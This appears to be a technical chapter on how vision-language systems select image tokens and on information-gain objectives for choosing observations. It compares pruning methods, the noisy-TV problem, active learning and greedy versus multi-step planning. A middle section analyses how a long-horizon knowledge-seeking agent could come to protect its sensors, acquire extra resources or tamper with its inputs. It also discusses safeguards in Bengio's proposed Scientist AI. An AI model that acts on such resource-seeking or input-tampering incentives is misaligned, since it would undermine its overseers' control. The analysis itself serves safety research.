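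VisionZip selects image tokens without using the question. It keeps the tokens that receive the most attention inside the image encoder and merges the others into a few summary tokens. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *VisionZip* that it scores at least 5% higher than earlier methods in almost all settings and makes the model's first pass over its input eight times faster. This saliency is learned, because the encoder's attention comes from training on other data.

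SparseVLM ranks visual tokens by how strongly the question's words attend to them inside the language model. According to *SparseVLM* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adding it to LLaVA cuts arithmetic operations by 54% and keeps 97% of the accuracy.

*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing the question helps by comparing two question-guided methods, SparseVLM and FastV, with two crude baselines. One baseline kept tokens at random, and the other averaged neighbouring tokens (pooling). The table shows the percentage of its full performance that LLaVA-1.5 kept with each method, averaged over eight tests.

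| Method | Uses the question | 144 tokens kept (25%) | 64 tokens kept (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | No | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| Random | No | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| SparseVLM | Yes | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| FastV, choosing within each part of the image | Yes | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| FastV | Yes | 89.8 | 78.2 |

The baselines ignore both the image content and the question, yet they still did better. FastV did poorly because its scores favour tokens late in the sequence, which come from the bottom of the image. Making it choose some tokens from each part of the image recovered much of the loss. So the table shows that these ways of using the question were flawed, not that the question is useless. It also suggests that many standard tests don't require much fine detail. Wen and colleagues note that other methods that prune without the text also have better reported results than FastV and SparseVLM on common tests.

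The question matters more when most of the input is irrelevant to it. In Visual Haystack, the model must use one clue to find the right image in a set and then determine whether it contains a named object. Wen and colleagues pruned all but 22% of the tokens. With only the relevant image supplied, SparseVLM scored 81.3%, compared with 75.2% for random selection and 86.5% for the unpruned model. With three images, FastV scored 58.3%, and a version of it that ignored the text scored 55.8%, about the same as random selection. The margins of error are around 1.5 points, so the three-image comparison is weaker evidence than the single-image one.

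On some tasks, using the question to choose tokens didn't prevent a large drop in performance. When the task was to draw a box around an object described in words, the model retained 23.2% of its full performance with random selection and 4.8% with SparseVLM. Wen and colleagues link the difference to how evenly the remaining tokens cover the image. Pruning can also make text harder to read. In tests reported in *S²Prune* (2026), keeping 160 of 729 tokens reduced a model's score on OCRBench, a text-reading test, from 49.7 to between 24.9 and 41.7, depending on the pruning method. Scores on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, stayed close to the original 45.3. A small word on a sign may depend on a handful of tokens, and losing any of them can make it unreadable.

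Choosing image tokens without regard to the question has an advantage in conversation, because the next question may be about a different part of the image. Khaki, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SparseVILA*, found that tokens chosen to suit one question became less and less useful in later rounds. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend VisionZip for multi-turn conversations.

*How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a selector loses by not knowing the question. The researchers searched for the best single set of tokens to keep for each image, whatever anyone might ask about it. A large model wrote roughly 34 practice questions and answers per image. The search then added one token at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the probability of the correct answers to a random fifth of the practice questions. The researchers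 tested the chosen tokens on separate questions, using two current models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B.

With a fifth of the tokens, the chosen set kept 96.2% of full performance, compared with 83.5% for the strongest existing method. When Cho and colleagues removed practice questions that overlapped with the test questions and repeated the search, the new set still kept 91.4%. The search also outperformed methods that used the actual question. Most of the performance that current pruning methods lose therefore seems to come from poor selection, and a selector can do well without access to the question. The search takes about half an hour per image on a high-end graphics processor, so it shows what is possible but isn't practical.

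The search never sees the final question, but it still depends on task performance because it keeps tokens that help the model answer practice questions. It can also exploit quirks of its objective. When Cho and colleagues used all the practice questions at every step, performance on the real questions fell to 75.6%, compared with an average of 93.4% over three runs with random fifths. They suspect that the full search had overfitted the practice questions. A designer who adopts a selector like this because it ignores the question would still need to check what the search rewarded.

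## Is maximising information a non-agentic objective?

A selector that ignores the final question still needs a way to rank its looks. It could score each look by its expected information gain, which is how much the look should reveal about something unknown. This score doesn't favour any answer, so it seems to let a selector choose well without pursuing anything in particular. That is roughly true of a selector that picks one look at a time from stored data, but it becomes less true as the selector plans further ahead and gains more ways to act.

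### How much a look is worth

Let ψ be the unknown and y the observation that a look returns. The expected information gain (EIG) of the look is the *mutual information* between the two, which has two equivalent forms:

EIG = H(ψ) − E[H(ψ | y)] = H(y) − E[H(y | ψ)].

H is entropy in bits, H(ψ | y) is the entropy of ψ that remains after observing y, and E is an average over the possibilities. The first form is the definition from the opening section. The second form is the uncertainty about what the look will show, minus the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who already knew ψ.

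In the 64-cell grid, the object's location has 6 bits of entropy. A first look at a block hits with probability 1/8, leaving 3 bits, and misses with probability 7/8, leaving 5.81. The average is 5.46 bits, so the look reduces the entropy by 0.54 bits on average. A first look at a single cell reduces it by only 0.12 bits on average, because the look will almost certainly miss.

A selector that always takes the most informative next look therefore carries out the adaptive search described earlier, which averages 8.75 looks. The selector doesn't need to plan in this grid because the information score gives immediate credit for narrowing the search, unlike a score that counts only finding the exact cell.

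### The flickering cell and the noisy television

We can add a 65th cell that never contains the object but has a light that is on or off at random, with equal probability, each time the selector looks. The result has one bit of entropy, more than any first look at a block or cell. But knowing where the object is wouldn't help predict the light, so the information gain about the object is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A selector that chose the least predictable result would watch the light forever, while one that maximised information about the object would ignore it.

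Researchers call this attraction to randomness the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, using a "curiosity" reward for prediction error:

r = −log p(φ(next observation) | current observation, action),

where φ is a compressed description of the observation. If what happens next is random, even an agent with a perfect model earns an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome. Training then favours whatever is most random.

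The problem didn't appear in the games, so Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze to demonstrate it. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With the curiosity reward added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently.

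One of the two versions they tested predicted only features that help identify the agent's last action, which should filter out a television the agent can't affect. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails once the agent has a remote control, because its actions can then change the channel. That paper traces the problem back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The first proposed solution was to reward a fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new reward of this kind, but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

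Expected information gain avoids the problem only if the model is right about what is noise. Suppose the selector's model wrongly assumes that the light is on exactly when the object is in the left half of the grid. The selector will predict a gain of 1 bit from looking at the light, more than from any block. After looking, it will rule out half the grid at random.

The designer also has to exclude noise from the unknown, ψ. If ψ includes the current state of the light, each observation of the light provides a full bit of real but useless information.

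### Information that doesn't help with the task

Irrelevant facts can be fixed rather than noisy. Suppose a noticeboard beside the grid shows a random 20-digit number that never changes. Reading it gives about 66 bits of information about the number and none about the object. A selector scored on information about everything in view would read the board first.

A similar problem arises in *active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label for training a model. Each label is the result of a look. The usual score, *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), takes the model's parameters θ as the unknown:

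BALD(x) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)],

where y is the label of example x. In practice, the program compares several plausible settings of the parameters. If half of them are certain that a picture shows a car and half are certain that it doesn't, the label is worth 1 bit. If they all put the chance at 50%, the label is worth nothing, like another look at the flickering light.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue that much of what a label reveals about the parameters may not improve any prediction that matters. In their example, a program takes noisy readings of a smooth unknown function whose values matter only between 0 and 1. It takes M readings, at the points M, 2M, and so on up to M². As M grows, the information the readings give about the function grows without limit, but the information about its values between 0 and 1 shrinks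 to zero. When M is 10, the readings in their set-up give about 5 bits in total and practically none about the values between 0 and 1.

Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), takes a prediction as the unknown:

EPIG(x) = E[H(y\*) − H(y\* | y)].

Here y\* is the label of a random *target input*, drawn from a distribution that represents the inputs the model will have to classify. The score measures how much a new label is expected to reduce uncertainty about y\*.

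They compared the two scores on several problems:

- *A large pool.* With 100,000 candidate inputs and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than choosing at random, whereas EPIG worked well. BALD kept selecting extreme inputs, and its results worsened as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more of them.
- *Standard datasets.* On telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG matched or beat BALD.
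- *Handwritten digits.* EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in three versions of the problem. Its advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to distinguish 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits equally.

EPIG also did well when the researchers drew its target inputs from the pool, without specifying which inputs the task involved. In the 1s-and-7s problem, only a fifth of these targets were relevant digits. But the task still influenced which inputs EPIG selected, because all the other digits shared the label "neither".

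If a designer does match the targets to the task, maximising information becomes almost the same objective as doing the task well. For classification, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the model's expected error on the targets after the new label arrives, with error measured by cross-entropy, a standard training loss. The selector is then optimising expected success at the task, as estimated by the model.

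However, the score does not favour any particular answer. Swapping the labels "guilty" and "innocent" leaves every entropy unchanged, so evidence for guilt scores no higher than equally strong evidence for innocence. The score also does not depend on whether the system's final answer earns a reward, so the selector gets no extra credit for evidence that leads to a well-rewarded but wrong answer. The choice of targets can still introduce partiality, because if they all concern one neighbourhood, the selector will concentrate on that neighbourhood.

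EPIG also takes more computation than BALD. For classification, the computation needed to score one candidate with BALD grows with the number of parameter settings compared, while for EPIG it grows with that number times the number of target inputs. With 100 of each, EPIG requires 10,000 combinations instead of 100.

*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses a form of EPIG that, for Gaussian processes with known settings, doesn't depend on the values of the readings. So a fixed schedule can again replace the selector in this case.

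### Light curtains guided by uncertainty

Information gain can also direct a physical sensor. Ancha, Raaj and colleagues (2020), in *Active Perception using Light Curtains for Autonomous Driving*, used it to place light curtains, which detect only objects that touch a chosen surface. Their program works as follows:

1. A cheap lidar with a single beam makes a rough, fixed scan of the scene.
2. A detector network estimates the probability p that there is an object, such as a car, at each location on a map.
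3. The program converts each probability into entropy. A location with p = 0.5 has 1 bit, and one with p = 0.99 has only 0.08.
4. It finds the curtain that covers the most total entropy, given how fast the laser's mirror can turn.
5. The detector runs again with the new measurements, and the program can then place another curtain.

Total entropy equals information gain only under the simplifying assumptions that locations are independent and that a curtain removes all uncertainty wherever it reaches and none elsewhere. If measurements in dense foliage left the detector unsure, the program might keep returning there, as in the "noisy television" problem. In a test with 10% noise in the curtain's measurements, the detection score fell by about 1 point with one curtain and by 8.5 points with three.

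The table shows results from two sets of simulated street scenes. The score is mean average precision, out of 100, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Placement of one curtain | Virtual KITTI | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|
| No curtain, detector trained on lidar alone | 42.4 | 60.7 |
| Flat curtain at a random distance | 41.3 | 60.4 |
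| Flat curtain at 15 metres, the best fixed distance | 45.0 | 60.7 |
| Flat curtain at the most uncertain distance | 39.4 | 60.4 |
| Curved curtain, choosing each point greedily by uncertainty | 39.2 | 60.6 |
| Curved curtain with the highest total uncertainty | 58.0 | 68.8 |

The full method performed much better than the others, but knowing where the detector was uncertain wasn't enough. A flat curtain at the most uncertain distance did no better than one at a random distance. A curved curtain didn't help either if the program chose its points one at a time, probably because the earlier choices kept the mirror from reaching later points that mattered more.

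The winning program plans in a narrow sense, because it chooses each point partly for the points it makes reachable later. But it receives no observation until the curtain is complete and doesn't account for where the next curtain will go, so it plans only one look at a time. It also doesn't use a trained policy to choose the curtain.

The most common failure was overconfidence. In one scene, the detector classified a tree as a car with near certainty, so the location had very little entropy and six curtains were placed elsewhere before one covered it. In other scenes, no curtain ever reached the error. Placing a few curtains at random would help here too.

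### Why an information score looks safe

An information score does not directly reward one outcome in the environment over another, so it lacks what Bengio and colleagues call goal-directedness. A selector looking for a lost child gets the same score whether it finds her in the park or at the station, as long as it is equally certain of her location.

An agent that seeks information also has less reason to interfere with its own input than one that seeks reward. A reward-seeking agent could gain by taking control of the channel that delivers the reward and sending itself the highest value. An information-seeking agent would learn nothing from a message it had written itself, because it would already know what the message said.

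But the working definition of agency also counts states of the system's own knowledge as goals, so a selector that chooses observations over many steps to learn more is still agentic. The question is what else it would do in pursuing that goal.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed a theoretical agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He calls it "completely autonomous" because it needs no teacher to provide rewards. The model is related to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward in any computable environment. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, in implementation, knowledge-seeking agents differ from the corresponding reward-seeking agent only in their utility function (the formula that scores what happens), so the planning is the same.

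In the version that maximises information gain, ψ is the identity of the world the agent is in. With a lifetime of m steps, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

H(ψ) − H(ψ | y₁, ..., yₘ).

It therefore judges a plan by how much it will know at the end of its life, so a step that reveals nothing now can still be worthwhile. An earlier version maximises the entropy of its observations instead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts this version, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

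Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that the information-gain version doesn't count noise as information. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which makes sense for an agent with a long horizon, since it may learn very little once stuck.

The same reasoning could extend to protecting equipment and acquiring more. Suppose, for example, that a sensor yields 0.5 bits per step. The selector can keep using it, take one very informative reading that destroys it, or spend the first step fetching a second sensor that doubles the later gains. The table gives the total information in bits.

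| Plan | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the sensor | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Take the look that destroys it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch a second sensor first | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The selector destroys its sensor when its horizon is one step, but protects it and gets another when the horizon is five or ten steps, even though nobody gave it a goal of keeping or collecting equipment.

Burda and colleagues saw something like this in video games. Their curiosity-driven agents generally learned to avoid dying, although they received no penalty for it and no signal that a game had ended. Death sent an agent back to the beginning, which it had seen many times and could already predict. In Pong, with curious agents controlling both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. These agents maximised prediction error rather than information gain, and only in games,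 but avoiding a return to familiar states would make sense under either objective.

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, predicts more generally that an agent rewarded for improving its predictions will put resources into whatever most limits its future learning, such as its sensors, memory, computing power or ability to act, until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. He presents this as a reason to build such agents. The prediction is still a hypothesis in a working draft, so it is better evidence that the incentive is plausible than that real systems respond to it.

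### When the objection applies

The worry about knowledge-seeking agents depends on several conditions, and a designer can remove some of them.

**The selector has a long horizon.** If only the next observation counts, fetching a second sensor is worth nothing, because the act of fetching reveals nothing by itself. A short horizon can still cause other harm, as with the selector that destroys its sensor.

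**It has a wide range of actions.** A system that can send messages, spend money or start programs may be able to fetch equipment, but a crop selector can't, however far ahead it plans.

**Its score depends on its effects in the world.** If the score is the reduction in uncertainty about where the object is *now*, the blind sweep in the earlier example earns all 6 bits, while looking at a block earns 0.54. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since it could do so by making the world more predictable. A score that adds up what each look reveals about the object's current cell has the opposite problem, because the selector could find the object, randomise its position and search again for another 6 bits.

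Neither trick works if the unknown is the object's *starting* cell, although the selector may still gain by disturbing the scene to get a better view.

The size of the unknown also matters, because a selector's total expected gain can't exceed H(ψ), however many looks it takes. For the object's starting cell, the limit is 6 bits, so in the example with two sensors, fetching the second would raise the ten-step total from 5 bits to at most 6, instead of 9. An agent trying to learn which world it is in has a far higher limit, so extra resources can remain useful for much longer. Even a small unknown doesn't fully remove the incentive, because noisy sensors always leave some doubt. A selector with no penalty for extra looks could keep taking them to reduce that doubt.

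These conditions show when resources would be useful, not that a system will pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges a broader form of the argument, that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power because it is useful for so many goals. With a knowledge-seeking agent, there is less need to generalise across goals, since one can ask directly whether a given resource would bring more information. But a learned selector might never discover that the resource would help, or the drawbacks of acquiring it might outweigh the benefits.

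### Choosing experiments without running them

Bengio and colleagues want to use information gain in scientific research while avoiding most of these conditions. Their proposed Scientist AI is a non-agentic system that maintains a probability distribution over theories and would use it to suggest experiments likely to distinguish between those theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

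There are usually too many possible experiments to score them all, so they propose training two networks. The first estimates information gain, and it learns from simulated examples:

1. A generator suggests an experiment.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory according to its current probability.
3. It samples a result that the experiment might give if the theory were true.
4. The target for the estimator is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is under the sampled theory than on average across all the theories.

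Averaged over many theories and results, this target equals the mutual information. The second network, the generator, learns to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is higher. If the probability were proportional to the gain, experiments worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 bits would be proposed 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Sampling this way puts less optimisation pressure on the estimator than always taking the top-scoring experiment, which might score highly only because the estimate is wrong.

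The design restricts each of the three conditions to some extent. The score covers one experiment at a time, so preparing later ones does not raise it. The system can only make suggestions. Its networks train on simulated results, so they receive no reward for changing the real world.

Bengio and colleagues still see a risk that a system designing real experiments could tamper with its sources of information. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

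An information score also ignores harm. Deliberately infecting volunteers might reveal more about a disease than studying stored blood samples, and the score alone would then favour infecting them. The proposal therefore includes a guardrail. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that an experiment would violate any plausible reading of the safety rules, and rejects the experiment if that probability is too high. The guardrail needs reliable judgements about harm.

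Whether the system remains non-agentic also depends on the people who run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query could turn it into an agent. The research cycle already returns new observations to the system, but people decide which suggestions to carry out. If they approved every suggestion automatically, the cycle would differ little from an agent that runs its own experiments, although the system would still look only one experiment ahead.

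## What is lost by looking only one step ahead, and does it prevent planning?

A selector that scores one look at a time, as Bengio and colleagues propose for choosing experiments, assigns no value to a look that only prepares for later ones. The loss is small on many problems, but almost total on a few where looks are worth much more together than separately. Whether a short horizon also stops a selector from planning depends on where the designer imposes it, because a program that searches only one step ahead may still have learned from rewards that arrived thirty steps later.

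### One step, k steps or the whole task

Let b stand for what the system currently knows, and let r(b, a) be the score it expects from look a. A *one-step* selector, also called greedy or myopic, takes the look with the highest r(b, a). A *k-step* selector adds what it expects to gain afterwards:

Q₁(b, a) = r(b, a)

Qₖ(b, a) = r(b, a) + E[max over a′ of Qₖ₋₁(b′, a′)].

Here b′ is the system's information after the look, and E averages over the look's possible results. The selector takes the look with the highest Qₖ, observes the result and recalculates. An *unbounded* selector counts every step until the task ends.

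*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the task of cutting a line into three pieces that are as equal as possible. A one-step selector first cuts in the middle, which is the best single cut, and then has to halve one of the halves. A two-step selector cuts at one third and two thirds.

The computation needed for a full search grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With A possible looks and O possible results of each, a full search over k steps has (A × O)ᵏ branches. The 64-cell grid has 72 looks (64 cells and 8 blocks) with two results each, which gives 144 branches for one step, 20,736 for two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ for eight. Many of these branches are equivalent, so a program could merge them, but real scenes are rarely as symmetrical as this grid.

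### When greedy choice is nearly as good

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition under which a greedy selector is provably close to the best possible one. Write Δ(e | ψ) for the expected increase in value from look e when the system has already seen the results ψ. The value is *adaptive submodular* if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. In other words, earlier results never make a look more valuable. If, in addition, no look has a negative expected value, then

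value of ℓ greedy looks > (1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × value of the best policy's k looks.

The greedy selector gets at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% of the best policy's value when both have the same number of looks, and at least 86% when it has twice as many.

The best policy's k looks would together close the gap between its value and what the greedy selector has achieved so far. Because returns diminish, at least one available look should close 1/k of that gap on average, and the greedy selector chooses a look at least that good. After k looks, the expected gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%, and this gives the 63% figure.

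Diminishing returns also save computation. A look's old score is an upper limit on its current score, so the program can skip any look whose old score is too low. This made the greedy algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems that Golovin and Krause tested.

Their condition doesn't directly address observations that change the scene, such as lifting a cloth to see what is under it. The guarantee is therefore most useful for attention over stored data and for sensors that don't change the scene.

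Information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns. In the grid, a look at a single cell is worth 0.12 bits at the start but 0.54 bits after a hit in its block. Greedy choice by information gain still works there, because it picks the same looks as greedy choice by another score that does have diminishing returns. That score is the total probability of the candidates that a look is expected to rule out, and for the same cell it falls from 0.031 to 0.027.

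*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the resulting bound for error-free tests. To identify the right candidate, a greedy selector needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many looks as the best policy, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. For 64 equally likely cells this bound is about 5.2, but the true factor is below 1.5, because the greedy search averages 8.75 looks and no search can average fewer than six.

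Greedy choice also has a guarantee for information gain itself. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that chooses which questions to ask its users. If the answers are independent of each other once the unknown is fixed, as the paper assumes, greedy choice obtains at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same number of questions chosen in advance would give. An adaptive strategy that looks ahead might do better than that set.

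### Two bits that are worthless apart

Suppose the answer to a task is "yes" if two independent fair bits, X and Y, differ, and "no" if they match. This is their *exclusive or*, written X XOR Y. Looking at X alone gives no information about the answer, because Y is still equally likely to match it or not, and the same is true of looking at Y alone. Looking at both gives 1 bit. The selector can also look at a hint that gives 0.1 bits, which means it agrees with the answer about 68% of the time.

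With two looks, a two-step selector reads X and Y and is always right. A one-step selector reads the hint first, because the hint is worth 0.1 bits and X and Y are each worth 0. X and Y are each still worth nothing alone after that, so whichever it reads second, its accuracy is 68%. With a third look it would also always be right, because it would read X second, having no better option, and Y would then be worth 0.9 bits. But if there were many weak hints, it would read those first.

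The example violates adaptive submodularity because the value of Y rises from 0 to 1 bit once the system has seen X. It also violates *BALAR*'s assumption, because anyone who knows the answer can work out Y from X.

Similar cases occur in ordinary images. A chart's legend shows which company each colour stands for, and its bars show which colour is tallest, so identifying the largest company requires a crop of each.

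Looking two steps ahead solves these problems, but no finite horizon solves every problem of this kind. If the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among ten random bits is odd or even, any nine of the bits reveal nothing about it, so a selector needs a horizon of ten to assign any value to reading the first. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also warns that a greedy rule can perform arbitrarily badly when tests complement each other.

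Golovin, Krause and Ray construct a larger example that fits the 64-cell grid. Number the cells in binary, with six digits each, and add a hidden switch that is on or off at random. The selector has three kinds of look:

- It can read the switch.
- It can check whether one chosen digit of the object's cell number matches the switch.
- It can look at a single cell.

Seven looks are enough to locate the object, one at the switch and six at the digits. But until the selector has taken one of those looks, each of them gives 0 bits of information about the object's cell, while checking a single cell always gives a little. A greedy selector therefore checks cells one at a time and needs about 32.5 looks on average.

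Golovin and colleagues fix this by changing the score, while the selector still looks only one step ahead. Their method, EC², links every pair of possibilities that would lead to different answers. A look cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two possibilities, and the selector picks the look expected to cut the most links, weighted by probability. In the grid with the switch, reading the switch cuts 75% of the links, while a first single-cell look cuts 4.6% on average, so EC² takes the seven-look route.

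Choosing looks for their information about everything, including the switch, would also work here, but it can fail elsewhere. If the task is only to say whether the object is in cell 64, one look at that cell is enough. A selector that maximizes information about the object's exact cell rates looks at all 64 cells equally, and if it picks among them at random, it needs about 32 looks on average.

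EC² does not always have the advantage either. Golovin and colleagues simulated experiments designed to find which economic theory best describes a person's choices. A fast approximation of EC² identified the theory more accurately than greedy information gain when the theories' parameters were fixed, but information gain did slightly better when the parameters were uncertain.

Many problems depart only mildly from diminishing returns. In *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, Fujii and Sakaue (2019) define a ratio that measures how close a problem is to adaptive submodularity, and use it to prove guarantees for greedy choice on a wider class of problems, including choosing which features of the data to measure. Greedy choice also performed well in their experiments on such problems.

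### What short horizons have cost in experiments

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, usually one column at a time, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. Measuring fewer columns shortens the scan. Bakker, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search*, trained networks to choose which column to measure next, based on the current reconstruction. The reward for each column was the resulting improvement in SSIM, a measure of the reconstruction's similarity to the true image that equals 1 for a perfect match.

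They varied the discount γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step between the choice and the reward. With γ = 0, only the immediate improvement counts, and with γ = 1, all later improvements count in full. The table shows the average SSIM of the final images after 16 or 28 chosen columns.

| Policy | Knee, 16 | Knee, 28 | Brain, 16 | Brain, 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random columns | 0.6948 | 0.6602 | 0.9020 | 0.5820 |
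| Fixed greedy order, built from the test images | 0.7213 | 0.7421 | 0.9099 | 0.8909 |
| Trained with γ = 1 | 0.7223 | 0.7421 | 0.9103 | 0.8886 |
| Trained with γ = 0.9 | 0.7232 | 0.7449 | 0.9106 | 0.8921 |
| Trained with γ = 0 (greedy) | 0.7230 | 0.7442 | 0.9106 | 0.8917 |

Greedy training performed as well as the best version and slightly better than the version that counted all later rewards (γ = 1). This is partly because rewards from many later steps make the training signal noisy. On the longer brain task, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates after 20 rounds of training was 13.4 for the greedy version and 1.2 for γ = 1. The far-sighted policies also adapted less to individual patients' images.

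The result therefore concerns what this training method could learn. A perfectly trained far-sighted policy can't do worse than a greedy one, but nobody knows how much better it would be here. The greedy version also had an advantage in training because it could compare eight alternative columns at every step. The others could branch only at the first step because the number of combinations grew too fast.

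A search for the source of a smell gives a closer estimate of the gap. In *Searching for a source without gradients*, Loisy and Eloy (2021) study a searcher that moves one cell at a time through a grid, trying to reach a hidden source in as few steps as possible. Turbulent air carries odour particles from the source, and the searcher detects them at random, more often when it is close. Computing an exact solution is infeasible even in two dimensions, because four moves, three possible observations and 100 steps give about 12¹⁰⁰ possible states of knowledge.

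Under *infotaxis*, the one-step information rule for this problem, the searcher always makes the move that should most reduce the entropy of the source's location. In almost every setting, infotaxis failed in fewer than 0.1% of searches. A rule that maximised the chance of finding the source on the very next step often failed in more than 1% or even 10% of searches. Both rules look one step ahead, so the choice of what to optimise made a large difference.

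Loisy and Eloy compared infotaxis with three alternatives. The first looks several steps ahead for information. The second, "space-aware infotaxis", looks only one step ahead but also takes distance into account. The third is a policy that a large network learned by reinforcement. It is probably close to optimal, because larger networks did no better. The table shows how much each alternative shortened the average search.

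| Alternative to infotaxis | 1D | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information over several steps | 7–40% | 3–11% | 3% |
| Space-aware infotaxis, one step | 10–50% | 5–15% | 2–3% |
| Learned, near-optimal policy | 20–50% | 5–15% | Not trained |

The loss from infotaxis is large on a line but modest in a plane. Looking further ahead for information isn't reliably better, and in one two-dimensional case a five-step search took longer than a one-step search. A longer horizon optimises more thoroughly for knowing where the source is, which is a different goal from reaching it. In the few settings where infotaxis often failed, the searcher had worked out the source's exact location from a distance, so going there would not have reduced its uncertainty any further.

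Foster and colleagues report a larger gap in experimental design. Their method, Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), trains a network on simulated experiments to choose measurements that maximise the information gained over the whole sequence. One test allowed 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources whose signals fade with distance. The total information was at least 10.9 for DAD and at most 9.1 for a one-step method that recalculated the best measurement each time. Once trained, DAD made all 30 choices in 0.05 seconds, while the one-step method took about two and a half hours.

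The short horizon probably explains only part of this difference. The one-step method did about as well as a fixed schedule, which suggests that its approximations were poor. Foster and colleagues give two likely reasons for DAD's lead, which are that the one-step method estimates what the system knows inaccurately and that DAD looks further ahead. On a problem with only four measurements, DAD's lead over the one-step method was about 2%, close to the margin of error.

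A smaller test isolates the effect of foresight. It has one source on a line, probably near 0, and allows two measurements. The exact one-step rule measures first at 0, which gives the source's distance but not its side, so the side for the second measurement has to be chosen at random. DAD learned to measure first at about −0.4, which distinguishes the two sides.

The same trade-off arises in human vision. Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019), in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, note that models of gaze have mostly covered only the next eye movement, and ask whether people plan further. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a way to test this, in which people search an irregular region too large to inspect at once for a target that is visible only within 6.5 degrees of where they are looking. The best pair of positions for two eye movements may not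 include the best position for one, as with the two cuts in a line.

According to the review, several studies have found evidence of planned gaze sequences, but people don't always choose well even in simple tasks. *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (Morvan and Maloney, 2012) used displays of three objects in which the best strategy changed abruptly at a certain spacing or size, but none of the observers changed strategy.

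### Three places to set a horizon

These losses are the price of a short horizon. What it buys in safety depends on which part of the system it restricts:

- *Run-time search:* how many steps ahead the program calculates before each look.
- *Training reward:* how many later results count when training adjusts a choice.
- *Selection among models:* how long developers measure the candidates before keeping one.

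The systems above show that the search and the training reward can have very different horizons.

| Selector | Steps searched at run time | Later results that shaped it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Infotaxis | 1 | None, because people wrote the rule |
| Loisy and Eloy's learned policy | 1 | All, until it reaches the source |
| DAD | 0 | All 30 measurements |
| Bakker and colleagues' greedy policy | 0 | Only the next column |

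DAD's code contains no search, but its first measurement, at −0.4, makes sense only because of the second. Training selected that choice for its later effects.

### How a value estimate brings the future back

Loisy and Eloy's learned policy shows how a one-step rule can take the distant future into account. It makes the move a that minimises

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [1 + v(s′)].

The symbol s is the searcher's current state, meaning its position and knowledge, s′ is a state it might be in after the move, and v(s′) is a network's estimate of how many steps would then remain. The program considers only the next state, but training adjusts v until the estimate for each state roughly equals one step plus the average estimate for the states that follow its best move. Information about the end of the search therefore passes backwards through the estimates, one step at a time, to the beginning.

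The same device solves the XOR problem. If a value estimate gives 1 bit of credit to the state of knowing X but not Y, a one-step rule will choose X over the hint. Such a selector has an unbounded horizon in the sense that matters for agency, because its choice depends on the results of all later steps.

A value estimate doesn't have to come from training. Space-aware infotaxis uses a formula that people wrote, based on the estimate

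D + 2^(H−1) − ½,

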